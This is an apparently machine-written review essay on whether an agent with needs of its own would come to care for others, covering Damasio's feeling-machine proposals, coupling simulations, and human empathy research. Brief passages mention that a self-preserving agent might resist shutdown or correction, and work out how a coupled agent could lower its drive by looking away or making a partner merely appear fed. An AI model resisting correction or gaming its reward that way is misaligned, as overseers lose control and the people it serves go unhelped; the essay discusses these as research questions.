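# Does human empathy show that an agent with needs of its own will care about others?

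## The claim that a machine with needs would care, and how human evidence can test it

Empathy is the capacity to grasp, and sometimes to share, what another being feels. Psychologists study it mostly to explain why people do or don't help one another, but a small group of neuroscientists and roboticists has applied it to machines. They propose that a machine will treat people decently only if it has a body, or some stand-in for one, that the world can damage and that the machine must keep in order. Such a machine, they think, could come to care about others much as humans do. The proposal depends on the claim that human concern for others grows out of having needs oneself, which psychology and neuroscience offer ways to test.

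### Where the proposal came from

The central figure is Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, who since the early 1990s has traced consciousness to bodily feelings such as hunger and pain. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, applied that view to robots. They complained that engineers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without settling whose goals these are. A living thing has a goal of its own, because it must first of all stay alive. Man and Damasio wanted machines to have the same "meta-goal of self-preservation", and they asked under what conditions a machine might "care about what they do or think". Here "care" means only that the machine's own conduct matters to it, and does not yet include concern for other people.

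Man and Damasio discuss safety in passages that the journalist Tom Siegfried reported in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Their robot would have a soft skin with electronic sensors, so that a cut would register as a danger to whatever lies beneath, and it would work out its own ways of staying intact. They suggested that such a robot would not threaten people, provided that it also had empathy. They offered two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and expected ethical behaviour to follow from "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Vulnerability would give the robot feelings of its own, but the safety of the design depended from the start on the link between those feelings and other people's.

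Four years later a larger team that included Man and Damasio turned the suggestion into a requirement. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) objected that engineers who work on artificial empathy teach machines to recognise feelings and perform sympathy, but leave out feeling itself. In their view this promotes "sociopathic" behaviour. In common speech, a sociopath is someone who reads other people well but feels little or nothing for them. They concluded that "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI is necessary" to prevent such behaviour. Critics who take them to say that vulnerability alone will make robots kind overlook the requirement that the AI also be fully empathic.

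*Artificial consciousness* describes a similar design by the roboticist Asada. He proposed giving a robot a model of the nervous system for pain, then a simulated mirror neuron system, a set of units that respond in the same way to the robot's own states and to those it observes in others. The robot would catch another's pain as people catch a yawn, and Asada hoped empathy would develop from this contagion.

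Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give the longest statement of the theory in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, with Damasio again as a co-author. They argue that an agent that can break permanently does best to keep many future options open, and they call this capacity to influence what happens next "empowerment". Other agents can widen those options or close them off. Over long periods, when everyone depends on everyone else, cooperation tends to open more options than fighting does, so an agent benefits from helping others stay in working order. A vulnerable agent also controls even its own body imperfectly, so it has no sharp line between itself and everything else, and it may begin to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself. The paper describes a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

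Much of this argument concerns partners who are useful to the agent. An agent that helps others because its own prospects depend on them has a reason to stop when its prospects no longer do. Only the last step, the blurring of self and partner, could extend the argument to partners who aren't useful. Christov-Moore and his co-authors accordingly write only that care "can" emerge. They also cite a simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), in which agents with needs of their own helped a partner only once the partner's need counted in their own drive, so having needs was not enough. Sanyal (2026) found the same with a different program in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*. Christov-Moore and his co-authors concede that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they answer that a powerful agent with no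 stake in the world may be more dangerous still.

Damasio has kept to the two-part demand. According to USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), a January article by the university writer Margaret Crable, he wants an empathic AI not only to decode the inner states of others but also to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". He has also obtained a US patent. As Crable describes the design, the machine would track internal variables that stand for its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good ones would steady it. If that is the whole mechanism, the designers decide which actions hurt the machine, and its needs serve to enforce their decisions. Such a machine would not discover through its own fragility that others matter.

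The bluntest version of the worry about present systems is in Damasio's new book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, where he writes that artificial minds "have nothing to lose". Cooperman (2026), in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, calls this line the ethical crux. But Damasio does not think that feeling guarantees goodness. In a September interview, Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he said that nobody can care, or fail to care, without being conscious, and that consciousness "empowers you to behave well or badly". Since he derives consciousness from the feelings by which a body regulates itself, this comes close to saying that needs are necessary for care but not sufficient.

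### The vocabulary, at a cold bus stop

Two strangers are waiting for a bus in January. The man has a coat and a scarf. The woman came out without either, and she is shivering.

His body is holding its temperature near 37 degrees, by shivering if it has to, and this keeping of internal states close to the values needed to survive or function is homeostasis. Yoshida and Man give it a simple mathematical form. They define a quantity called drive, D, which grows as the internal state moves away from its target, and they reward the agent at each step in proportion to the fall in drive:

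reward = β × (D before − D after)

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Wrapping the scarf tighter brings the man closer to his target, so D falls and the reward is positive. Standing in the wind makes it negative. Nothing in the formula mentions the woman.

The man is also vulnerable, in the narrow sense that he has a state that must stay within limits, and leaving those limits makes it harder to recover. If he gets cold enough, his fingers go numb and he can't button up to get warm. A stone gets cold too, but it doesn't lose any ability to warm itself. The man also has interoception, which means he senses the state of his own body, such as the ache in his fingers, his hunger if he skipped lunch, or his heartbeat if he ran for the stop.

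When a man sees a woman's hunched shoulders and works out that she is freezing, he is using cognitive empathy. This requires no warmth, and a pickpocket could use the same insight to judge that she is distracted. If he comes to feel something like her misery because she feels it, he has affective empathy. One theory is that he does this through self-simulation, understanding her state by using his own bodily or emotional responses as a model of it. *A hypothetical neurological association between dehumanization and human rights abuses* brings together two lines of brain research on this. Craig described a neural system that represents the physiological condition of one's own body, and Singer's team concluded that the brain's affective response to pain also provides a sense of other people's pain by simulating it. For Damasio's group, this simulation connects having needs to caring about someone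 else's. On this view, a creature that could not feel cold could not simulate the woman's cold.

What the man does next depends on which feeling he is left with. Empathic concern is feeling for her and wishing she were warmer. Empathic distress is feeling bad himself at the sight of her and wishing to end his own discomfort. Giving her the scarf would satisfy either wish. If he feels only distress, walking to the far end of the shelter and looking at his phone would also work. Prosocial behaviour is any action that benefits another, so giving her the scarf counts even if he does it to impress the other passengers.

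The engineers add homeostatic coupling to the scene, which means they make the man's drive, D, also depend on the woman's need. D rises when she gets colder and falls when she warms up, so he would have to attend to her temperature to bring D down.

### Four propositions

"Care" covers both a feeling and a readiness to act on it. In the bus stop example, the man would care if his empathic concern were strong enough to make him give up his scarf. The claim that needs lead to care in this sense combines several claims that could be true or false independently.

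- Necessity: without needs there is no care. Someone who could never be cold, hungry or hurt would not mind that the woman is cold.
- Sufficiency: needs produce care. Because the man can freeze, he will come to mind that she is freezing.
- Degree: more need, or a keener sense of it, brings more care. A man who has slept rough, or who feels the cold sharply, will be quicker with the scarf.
- Reach: care extends to those unlike oneself. He would mind as much if she spoke another language, supported the rival team or were a stray dog.

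Damasio's group asserts Necessity outright in the 2023 paper. It does not assert Sufficiency in the bare form given here, because it asks for affective empathy as well as vulnerability. The bare and combined forms therefore need separate tests. The combined form also leaves it unclear what vulnerability adds, because if engineers install the link to other people's feelings by hand, that link alone may produce the caring. The group would reply, as it does about simulation, that a link needs feelings to connect to.

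The group does not state Degree explicitly, but we would expect it to be true if need produced concern, and psychologists have more data on it than on the other propositions. Whether any of this helps with machines depends on Reach. A robot that cared only about other robots with batteries would satisfy Sufficiency but would not care about people.

### What human data can settle

*Why care resists coding* takes up the care theorist Engster's argument, which bases an ethics on the fact that all people are perpetually vulnerable in different ways and so always have some claim on each other's support. This universality strengthens the ethical argument but is a serious problem for controlled comparison, because there is no invulnerable group to compare with the vulnerable one. Researchers can compare people with more and less hardship, or with sharper and duller bodily signals, and learn how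 concern varies within the human range of need. These comparisons can't show what would happen to concern in an agent with no needs. People who feel no pain come closest to the missing group, but they still get hungry, fall ill and die.

The claim that caring requires needs is therefore very hard to refute with human evidence. A counterexample would be a being that cares but has no needs, and all humans have needs. Human data can at most weaken the claim piece by piece, by showing that people who lack a particular signal care about as much as everyone else.

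Sufficiency is easier to refute. A being that has needs and does not care would be enough, and callous people, including those with marked psychopathy, seem to fit that description. Crable grants this in passing when she notes that human sociopaths do at least fear repercussions for themselves. However, callous people are not evidence against Necessity. They don't refute the combined claim either, since they appear not to share other people's feelings, which that claim requires. Evidence against the combined claim would have to come from people who are vulnerable and share another's distress but still turn away.

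The kindness of ordinary people doesn't establish Sufficiency either. Nearly everyone who grew up to care about others had needs, but nearly everyone also had somebody who looked after them as a baby, a language in which to hear about other people's troubles, and neighbours who disapproved of cruelty. Any of these might explain why they care. Christov-Moore and colleagues raise a further reason for doubt in their 2025 paper, which is that solitary organisms live under the same conditions of embodiment as social ones. They suggest that a solitary life may be a local optimum, a strategy that evolution settled into although better ones existed. Even if they are right, something besides vulnerability must explain why some animals stayed solitary and others didn't.

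Most of the evidence on Degree is correlational. In a recent study from Damasio's own institute, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) recruited 318 adults online and gave them a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a 36-item questionnaire on empathy, and a set of games and moral dilemmas. The three traits were linked most strongly through "affective dissonance", which means taking pleasure in other people's pain. This shows which scores go together, but not whether a failure to share feelings makes people callous, callous people stop sharing feelings, or a third factor such as temperament or upbringing produces both. Experimenters can't randomly assign people's upbringing, but they can test the effects of stress or hunger by randomly choosing who gets a stressful task or misses a meal.

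Self-reported empathy is weak evidence that anyone will help. The empathy scale that Lulla and colleagues used asks people to describe themselves, so it picks up insight and vanity along with empathy. The researchers describe its "affective resonance" subscale as derived from affective empathy but then explain it as empathic concern, sympathy and compassion, so a high scorer might be a person who catches others' distress or one who wants to relieve it. Participants also give up nothing by describing themselves as empathic. The same participants played a game in which a lie raised their own payoff and lowered someone else's, which is a more direct test of whether they care about others. People also don't always use the empathy they have. *In praise of empathic AI* points out that they tire of it and tend to avoid it, especially for strangers and outgroups. Studies that count donations, shared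 money or electric shocks accepted on another's behalf therefore deserve more weight than questionnaires.

Evidence that needs make humans kind would transfer poorly to machines. Even if the effect were reliable in humans, it might depend on also having a mammalian brain and a long childhood, and a robot has neither. Damasio himself told readers of his book that if a machine ever acquires a sense of itself, "it will not be a consciousness like ours". Evidence against the claim transfers better, at least where the claim is a general one. If needs fail to produce care even in a species with every other advantage, a designer has little reason to expect needs alone to produce it in a machine.

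| Body of evidence | Proposition it tests | Finding that would count against the proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing another's distress | Sufficiency, in the combined form | People feel the distress and leave instead of helping |
| No pain, or unread feelings | Necessity and Degree | Concern stays normal without the signal |
| Psychopathy | Sufficiency, in the bare form | People look after themselves and disregard others |
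| Fear sensitivity, including in kidney donors | Degree | Sensitivity to fear has no relation to concern |
| Hardship in adults | Degree | Those who suffered more help no more |
| Early care in children | Sufficiency | Concern follows the care a child received, at equal need |
| Stress, hunger and scarcity | Degree | People in greater need give less |
| Power and wealth | Degree | People with less to fear give as much or more |
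| Own group and outsiders | Reach | Concern stops at the edge of the group |
| Other species | Reach | Concern fades as bodies and needs diverge |

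## Sharing another's distress, and whether one helps or escapes

Damasio's group wants machines to have needs of their own and to share the feelings of others. Whether this is enough for a machine to care about others depends on what a shared feeling makes it want. Someone who shares another person's distress may want to help, or may only want to stop feeling distressed, which is often possible by leaving.

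Kingson Man, who wrote the 2019 paper on feeling machines with Damasio, has worked with Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University to test the combination on simulated agents that could not leave. Social psychologists have run much the same test on people, but allowed some of them to leave.

### The food-sharing game

Yoshida and Man based their set-up on an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who put two capuchin monkeys on opposite sides of a mesh, gave only one of them food and found that it would share. In the simulated version, one agent, the possessor, has the food, and the other, the partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent turns Low with probability 0.1 at every step, and a Low agent stays Low until it eats. The possessor can choose EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which does the same for the partner. If either agent stays Low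 for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and a new one begins.

The possessor learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. Its reward is the fall in its drive, D, as at the bus stop. D is 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. (These are the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05, the weights that express how desirable each state is.) The experiment compared four kinds of possessor, with twenty training runs for each:

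- None: D depends on the possessor's own energy and nothing else.
- Cognitive: the possessor also sees the partner's energy, but D stays as it was.
- Affective: the possessor can't see the partner's energy, but the partner's drive enters its own.
- Full: the possessor sees the partner's energy and has the partner's drive in its own.

For the affective and full possessors the formula is

D = D_self + w × D_partner

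with w = 0.5, so the partner's hunger weighs half as much as the possessor's own.

Without coupling, the possessors rarely passed food and their episodes stayed short throughout training, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. The coupled possessors learned to keep both agents fed. Those in the affective condition couldn't tell when the partner was hungry, so they passed food more often than it needed. Those in the full condition learned to pass food when the partner's energy was Low.

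The uncoupled possessors were bound to fail. Every PASS leaves the possessor with a one-in-ten chance of going hungry, so EAT is always the better choice for its own energy, and no amount of training could make it generous. It could see the partner's hunger but had no use for that information. The game is therefore little evidence about learning, but it does show that keeping oneself in order and keeping somebody else in order are different goals. The first version of *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) concluded that helping requires some motive beyond the agent's own homeostasis. Man also co-wrote the 2023 paper that called vulnerability necessary, so this rejection of bare Sufficiency comes from inside the group.

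A world in which agents need each other is a harder case for the sceptic. Yoshida and Man built one, an open field where both agents can move, gather food and share it. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other feeds it, and random accidents disable each agent with probability 0.0005 per step. This comes close to the mutual dependence that Christov-Moore and his co-authors thought would make helping benefit the helper, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

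The proponents can fairly reply that the agents barely looked ahead. The program discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for only 37 per cent of an immediate one, while an accident disables a given agent about once in 2,000 steps. The prospect of needing a rescuer therefore had almost no weight in the agents' decisions. A more far-sighted agent might have kept its partner alive as insurance, but that motive would have given it no reason to feed a partner that could never return the favour.

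Coupling doesn't guarantee help either. In Sanyal's program, an agent must carry food from one end of a corridor to a partner at the other. When living took little energy, the agent helped at every coupling strength tried from 0.25 up. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy, and changed how much energy food supplied, the agent never helped, even at a coupling of 1.0, where the partner's shortfall weighs as much as the agent's own. One small hand-built program can only show that this can happen. Still, the result counts against Degree, because the agent helped less when it was under more pressure.

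### Reading a partner through oneself

In these experiments, the possessor read the partner's energy level directly from the simulation, which no animal or robot could do. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed random network computes from its energy, much as a face might show hunger. The possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to infer one from the other. In a simple form of self-simulation, it then applies this decoder to the partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy.

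They tested the decoder in the food-sharing game and in a grid world, a row of five squares with food at one end and the partner stuck at the other. In some runs they left the decoder untrained, so its guesses from expressions were more or less arbitrary. The figures below show the average number of steps both agents survived in the grid, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over twenty runs.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
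|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sees the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, sees the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step in this world, and the episode ends when either agent reaches −1. An agent that started at its target of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps. So the cognitive possessors' partners lived about as long as they would have alone.

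The untrained column shows an odd result. A coupled possessor with a meaningless decoder still kept its partner alive three or more times as long as an uncoupled one. This did not happen in the food-sharing game. Yoshida and Man suspect the grid's continuous energy levels are involved, but they leave the question open. The intervals for the affective possessors overlap so widely that training may not have helped them at all, and its benefit is clear only in the full condition. Apparently an agent can do a fair amount of good with a poor idea of what its partner feels, provided that something about the partner affects it. But in Sanyal's program, an incorrect reading of the partner's energy stopped the helping altogether.

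The decoder works because both agents use identical networks to turn energy into expression. The paper justifies this by analogy with animals of one species, which show their feelings in similar ways, but the decoder might not work between agents with different bodies.

In the coupling formula, the agent's own need only competes with helping. If an engineer deletes D_self, the possessor's drive consists of the partner's hunger alone, and it passes food at every step. The proponents can reply that an agent without states of its own would have nothing to train its decoder on, and so couldn't find out what the partner needs. That seems fair, but the decoder requires only that the agent's states vary and can be seen from outside, so it would work equally well if running low did the agent no harm.

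### An exit for the coupled agent

The coupled possessor shares its partner's distress and can do only one thing about it. Yoshida and Man's numbers can be used to calculate what would happen if it had another option. The calculation below is not theirs, and it covers only the next step.

Suppose a possessor's energy is High and its partner's is Low. If the possessor eats the food, neither level changes, and its drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or about 1.55. If it passes the food, the partner adds only 0.5 × 0.05 to the drive, but the possessor now has a one-in-ten chance of turning Low, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. The total is 0.37, which is lower than 1.55, so the possessor passes the food.

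We can add an action called LOOK AWAY. The possessor loses its meal, as it does with PASS, but w is set to 0. This removes the partner's hunger from the sum and leaves only the possessor's own 0.35, so looking away beats helping.

| Energy | EAT | PASS | LOOK AWAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor High, partner Low | 1.55 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Both Low | 1.55 | 3.02 | 3.00 |

When both agents are Low, the possessor feeds itself first, and would do so for any w below 1. It would go hungry to feed its partner only if it gave the partner's need more weight than its own.

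Looking away beats helping by only about 0.026 before rounding, so the result depends on how well looking away works. Suppose the possessor can't quite forget the partner, and looking away lowers w to a small remainder instead of 0. The partner is still hungry, so the remainder multiplies a drive of 3.00. Even a faint memory of the partner would then be enough to make the possessor help, because looking away wins only if the remainder is below about 0.009, which is less than 2 per cent of the original coupling.

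The choice also depends on whether looking away means giving up a meal. If the possessor could look away and still eat, it would prefer that to helping as long as the remaining coupling was below about 0.11, a fifth of the original. The effect of looking away also has to last. If the coupling returned at the next step, the possessor would have to give up another meal to look away again, whereas a fed partner stays High for ten steps on average.

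Engineers can deny the agent an exit by fixing w and leaving it no means of changing it, as Yoshida and Man in effect did. This is easy in a game with two actions, but an agent that can do more will have other ways to lower D. With a self-decoder, for instance, the coupling depends on how the partner looks, so an agent that could make its partner look well fed would get the same relief as from feeding it. Humans have exits too, and from about 1980 the psychologist Daniel Batson set out to learn who takes them.

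### Batson's experiments with easy and hard escape

Batson argued against the view that people help in order to stop feeling bad. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and small children, quotes Darwin, who thought that we relieve another's suffering "in order that our own painful feelings may be at the same time relieved". Psychologists call this the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis, and it describes the coupled possessor exactly. Batson held that empathy can also make us want the other person's good for its own sake. By "empathy" he meant empathic concern, as in the bus stop example, so that term is clearer for his experiments.

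The two views differ about what happens when leaving is easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the best-known experiment, which Batson and his team published in 1981. Students watched a recording of an actress, "Elaine", which they believed was a live broadcast of another student receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place. Some students heard that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, while others heard that they could leave.

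To vary concern, the team gave each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers closely matched the student's own in half the cases and were very different in the other half. A student who only wants relief should help when the alternative is watching eight more trials and go home when free to leave, however similar Elaine seems. If concern is a wish for Elaine's own good, students who feel it should be just as likely to help when they are free to leave, since going home does nothing for her.

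Students with little in common with Elaine helped less when they could leave, as if they wanted relief, while students who resembled her kept helping even then. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a summary by researchers from the programme, reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments built on this logic, with different kinds of need and means of escape.

Shocks could hurt all of these students, and all of them saw the same tape, but their helping varied with their concern for Elaine and how easily they could leave. The students who left when they could are about as close as an experiment comes to a counterexample to the combined claim, which would be someone vulnerable who is upset at another's pain and walks away from it. They are not a clear counterexample because the team did not establish that their discomfort was a copy of Elaine's. It might have been ordinary queasiness at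 watching electric shocks.

One of the later experiments broke the pattern. The experimenters told the students that the shocks they would take on were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of concern then behaved as if they wanted relief, helping less when they could easily leave. Batson reasonably suggests that they still wished Elaine well but wished more strongly to avoid the pain. This also means that concern of this sort gave way once helping would hurt the helper enough, much as a coupled possessor feeds itself first when both agents are Low.

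Defenders of the relief hypothesis replied to the main results that walking out of the room ends the sight of Elaine but not the thought of her, and students who felt close to her may have known that they would go on thinking about her. Few people could leave their own mother in distress and feel fine outside. In the formula, this means that leaving doesn't reduce w to 0. The objection has some force because, by the arithmetic above, even a very small remaining w is enough to make a purely self-interested agent help.

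In *Altruism or psychological escape*, Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested the relief hypothesis by varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. In both experiments, those who felt concern helped more, even when they expected to forget easily. But the first experiment suggested that the wish to escape thoughts of the victim may be a separate motive for helping, so the relief hypothesis probably describes some helpers, though not all.

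Another rival explanation is that people help because they fear what others will think. Batson and Shaw (1991) suggest that even someone who gives up a place in a rescue craft may be escaping the guilt and shame of letting others die. Batson's team tested whether people help to avoid others' disapproval. Participants read two notes from Janet Arnold, an invented first-year student, who wrote that she was lonely and hoped to find a friend. Some believed that nobody would know whether they had offered to spend time with her, because their replies went into sealed envelopes and Janet would not hear that anyone had asked them. Others believed that both the experimenter and Janet would know. Those instructed to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those instructed to stay objective, whether or not anyone would find out.

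The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not consider the question settled. For example, participants who believed that God punishes the callous would have shown the same pattern, even when sealed envelopes hid their choices from other people. People may also help because they want to comply with a norm, which is neither selfish nor a wish for anyone's good. These doubts matter less to someone who wants a machine to behave well than to a philosopher asking whether altruism exists, because a machine that follows a norm and stays to help when it could leave would be good enough. The basic link between concern and helping seems sound. Most of the early experiments were small, but a preregistered online study of 680 participants by McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018 clearly supported this link.

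The objection closest to Damasio's camp is that helpers stop distinguishing themselves from the person they help. This resembles the last step of the 2025 argument, in which a vulnerable agent comes to treat its partner as an extension of itself. In 1997 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues showed people seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair best depicted their relation to someone in need. They also asked how readily people would call the two of them "we". They reported that this sense of oneness led people to help and that concern had no separate effect. Batson's team replied with two experiments that corrected faults in the method, and found that concern did lead people to help.

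Choosing overlapping circles isn't the same as believing that one is the other person, as the encyclopedia points out. A woman of 30 who saves for her own old age is both giver and receiver, but nobody in these studies thought they were the same person as a stranger. The proponents could accept this and say that they need only a partial merging, like a w of 0.5. But then the agent would again have a share of someone else's distress and a motive to get rid of it.

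### Training people in empathy and in compassion

Batson's team relied on the feelings that a questionnaire or an instruction could produce in an afternoon, while Tania Singer's group in Zurich and Leipzig tried to cultivate the feelings deliberately. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, start from the idea that sharing another's suffering can turn into either empathic distress or empathic concern, which they call compassion.

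*Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014) reports a study in which the same volunteers trained first in empathy and then in compassion. For about a week, they practised feeling the suffering of others as if it were their own, with phrases such as "I share your pain". They then spent another week silently wishing happiness and health to a series of people, from a friend to someone they found difficult. A control group learned to memorise lists by placing the items along an imagined route through Zurich. Before, between and after the trainings, everyone watched short documentary clips in a brain scanner, some of people in distress and some of ordinary life.

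Empathy training increased people's negative feelings in response to scenes of both suffering and everyday life. It also increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. Compassion training returned negative feelings to their starting level and added positive ones. It increased activity in other regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which earlier work had linked with affiliation and reward. In a separate study of compassion training alone, positive feelings rose while negative feelings didn't change, so compassion did not work by numbing people to what they saw.

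This study is the best direct evidence that sharing more pain is not the same as feeling more concern, but it has weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* lists it as non-randomised, with 25 women in the trained group and 28 in the control group. The same review reports that the amount of practice did not correlate with any outcome, which makes it harder to credit the training for the results. Everyone learned empathy before compassion, so some of the recovery in the second week could have come from stopping the empathy practice. The participants also rated their own feelings after a teacher had told them what to feel.

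The study didn't measure helping. The group invented a computer game to do that, and participants played it before and after a day of compassion training (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011, *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*). Players steer a figure through a maze towards a treasure worth half a Swiss franc, and coloured gates fall across the path. A player can use one of her own keys to free another player, who appears to be a stranger at a different institute. In some rounds she knows there is a 25 per cent chance she will need the key herself.

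After training in compassion, 27 women helped more than before, while 32 women trained in memory did not. The increase in the compassion group was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the women joined groups according to their availability. Neither group gave away more in the dictator game, where a player divides a sum of money with someone who has none.

In a later experiment with a more telling control group, Weng, Fox and colleagues randomly assigned people to two weeks of online training in either compassion or reappraisal (*The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, 2015). Reappraisal means learning to think about upsetting things in a way that makes them less upsetting. It is a form of psychological escape, since it relieves the person who does it without helping the sufferer. Afterwards, the participants watched one player treat another unfairly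 over $10 and could spend up to $5 of their own money to help the victim, who would get double whatever they spent. The compassion group gave more to the victim than the reappraisal group did.

Since both groups had trained, the gap could equally mean that reappraisal made people less generous or that compassion made them more generous. Either way, people who had learned to manage their own discomfort gave less than people who had learned to wish others well. Compassion practice may not be the only training that increases helping. Klimecki and Singer mention a study in which people who had practised compassion were more likely to give up their seat to someone on crutches, but so were people who had practised mindfulness, which isn't directed at other people.

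None of these experiments measured helping after training in empathy alone. Doing so would directly test the combined claim, which predicts that people who have learned to feel a stranger's pain as their own will do more for strangers.

### Distress, withdrawal and burnout

Klimecki and Singer define empathic distress partly by the motive to withdraw, so finding that people in this state want to withdraw would be uninformative. Evidence that empathic distress drives people away has to come from what distressed people do, or at least from what they say they would do about a particular emergency.

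*Psychological barriers to bystander AED use*, a study from June 2026, comes close to testing this. It compared people's empathy scores with their willingness to help if a stranger's heart stopped, by running up and calling for help, fetching a defibrillator or using it. Among people high in empathic concern, 92.1 per cent were highly willing to run up and call for help, compared with 55.4 per cent of those low in it. But only 18.9 per cent of people high in personal distress were highly willing to fetch and use a defibrillator, compared with 32.4 per cent of those low in distress.

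The association with distress was weaker than the one with concern. For running up to the victim, the odds ratio was 0.78 for distress and 3.34 for concern, where 1 would mean no relation. These are crude associations between self-reports. A high distress score may also reflect a tendency to panic in emergencies, which would make people wary of a defibrillator whether or not they share the victim's suffering.

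Other recent findings point the same way, but the evidence is not much stronger. *Fluctuations and individual differences in empathy interact with stress* found that increases in self-focused distress were associated with worse mental health, parenting and relationships, mainly when people were under heavy stress, but it did not measure help for strangers. *How do childhood abuse and neglect affect prosocial behavior?* found that people who reported more emotional abuse in childhood also reported more personal distress, which predicted slightly less prosocial behaviour (β = −0.10).

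The evidence that sharing others' suffering leads to burnout is thinner than the idea's prominence in the literature suggests. Klimecki and Singer write that too much shared suffering, day after day, can easily lead to exhaustion and burnout, but they cite their own earlier reviews for this. Their training studies lasted a week or two and recorded how people felt while watching videos. The idea is plausible for nurses and others whose work keeps them close to suffering. A nurse on shift is in something like the hard-escape condition because she can't leave the ward, and if she is distressed, her only way to relieve it may be to feel less.

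## People who feel no pain or cannot read their own feelings

Yoshida and Man gave their simulated agents a decoder that learned to recognise a partner's hunger from the agent's own. If the partner had been in a state that the agent never entered, the decoder would have had no examples to learn from. Some people are in a similar position because they were born unable to feel pain or, more often, because they have ordinary feelings but can't tell what they are. If caring about someone depends on having the same needs and sensing them, these people should care less than others do, at least about someone in a state they can't feel or identify in themselves.

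### What self-simulation predicts

Neuroscientists use the term "shared representations account" for the idea that people understand another person's pain by simulating it in themselves. On this account, when a man sees a stranger shut her hand in a car door, his brain responds partly as it would if he had injured his own hand. The response is unpleasant, so her injury bothers him, and he judges how badly she is hurt by how strong the response is.

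So a man who has never felt pain should have trouble judging how much the door hurt the stranger, and the sight should bother him less. A man who has just taken a strong painkiller should also react less than usual. Someone who has normal feelings but can't identify them would have a working model of her that he can't read, so he should understand her poorly too.

### Born without pain

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes how the researchers pricked, pinched and pressed the patients' limbs and faces, and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees. The patients did not even grimace. The fault was in the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals from the body, not in the brain.

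People who feel no pain are at least as vulnerable as anyone else, because their bodies are just as easily damaged and they get no warning when it happens. Some mutilate themselves as children. They need to stay intact but lack the main signal of that need, so studying them can test whether the signal matters separately from the need.

The researchers gave the patients and a larger control group several tests that differed in how much they revealed about the other person's feelings.

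| Test | What the patients had to go on | Result compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rating imagined events, such as dental drilling without a painkiller | A description in words | No difference |
| Judging pain from faces | The expression | Very similar |
| Rating video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar | The event, with no visible or audible sign of pain | Lower and more variable ratings, and less aversive emotion |
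| Questionnaire on emotional empathy | Their knowledge of themselves | No difference |

So the patients knew what hurts people and could see pain in a face. They made mistakes when they had only the accident itself to judge by, because they had no memory of how a fall hurts. They were also less bothered by these accidents.

Patients with higher empathy scores, who described themselves as more affected by other people's emotions, gave higher pain ratings for both faces and accidents. The controls showed no such link. Danziger and his co-authors concluded that people can empathize with another's pain without a normal experience of pain themselves. But people who lack that experience may badly underestimate another's pain when there are few emotional cues, unless they have enough empathy to make up for it.

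The findings of "no difference" are weaker evidence than they seem. Even with unlimited controls, a study of 12 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. These studies could easily have missed a moderate loss of empathy.

Danziger later scanned the brains of 13 such patients and 13 controls while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Like the controls, the patients activated the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which also responded more strongly after Singer's empathy training. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*) that his team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups" in these regions.

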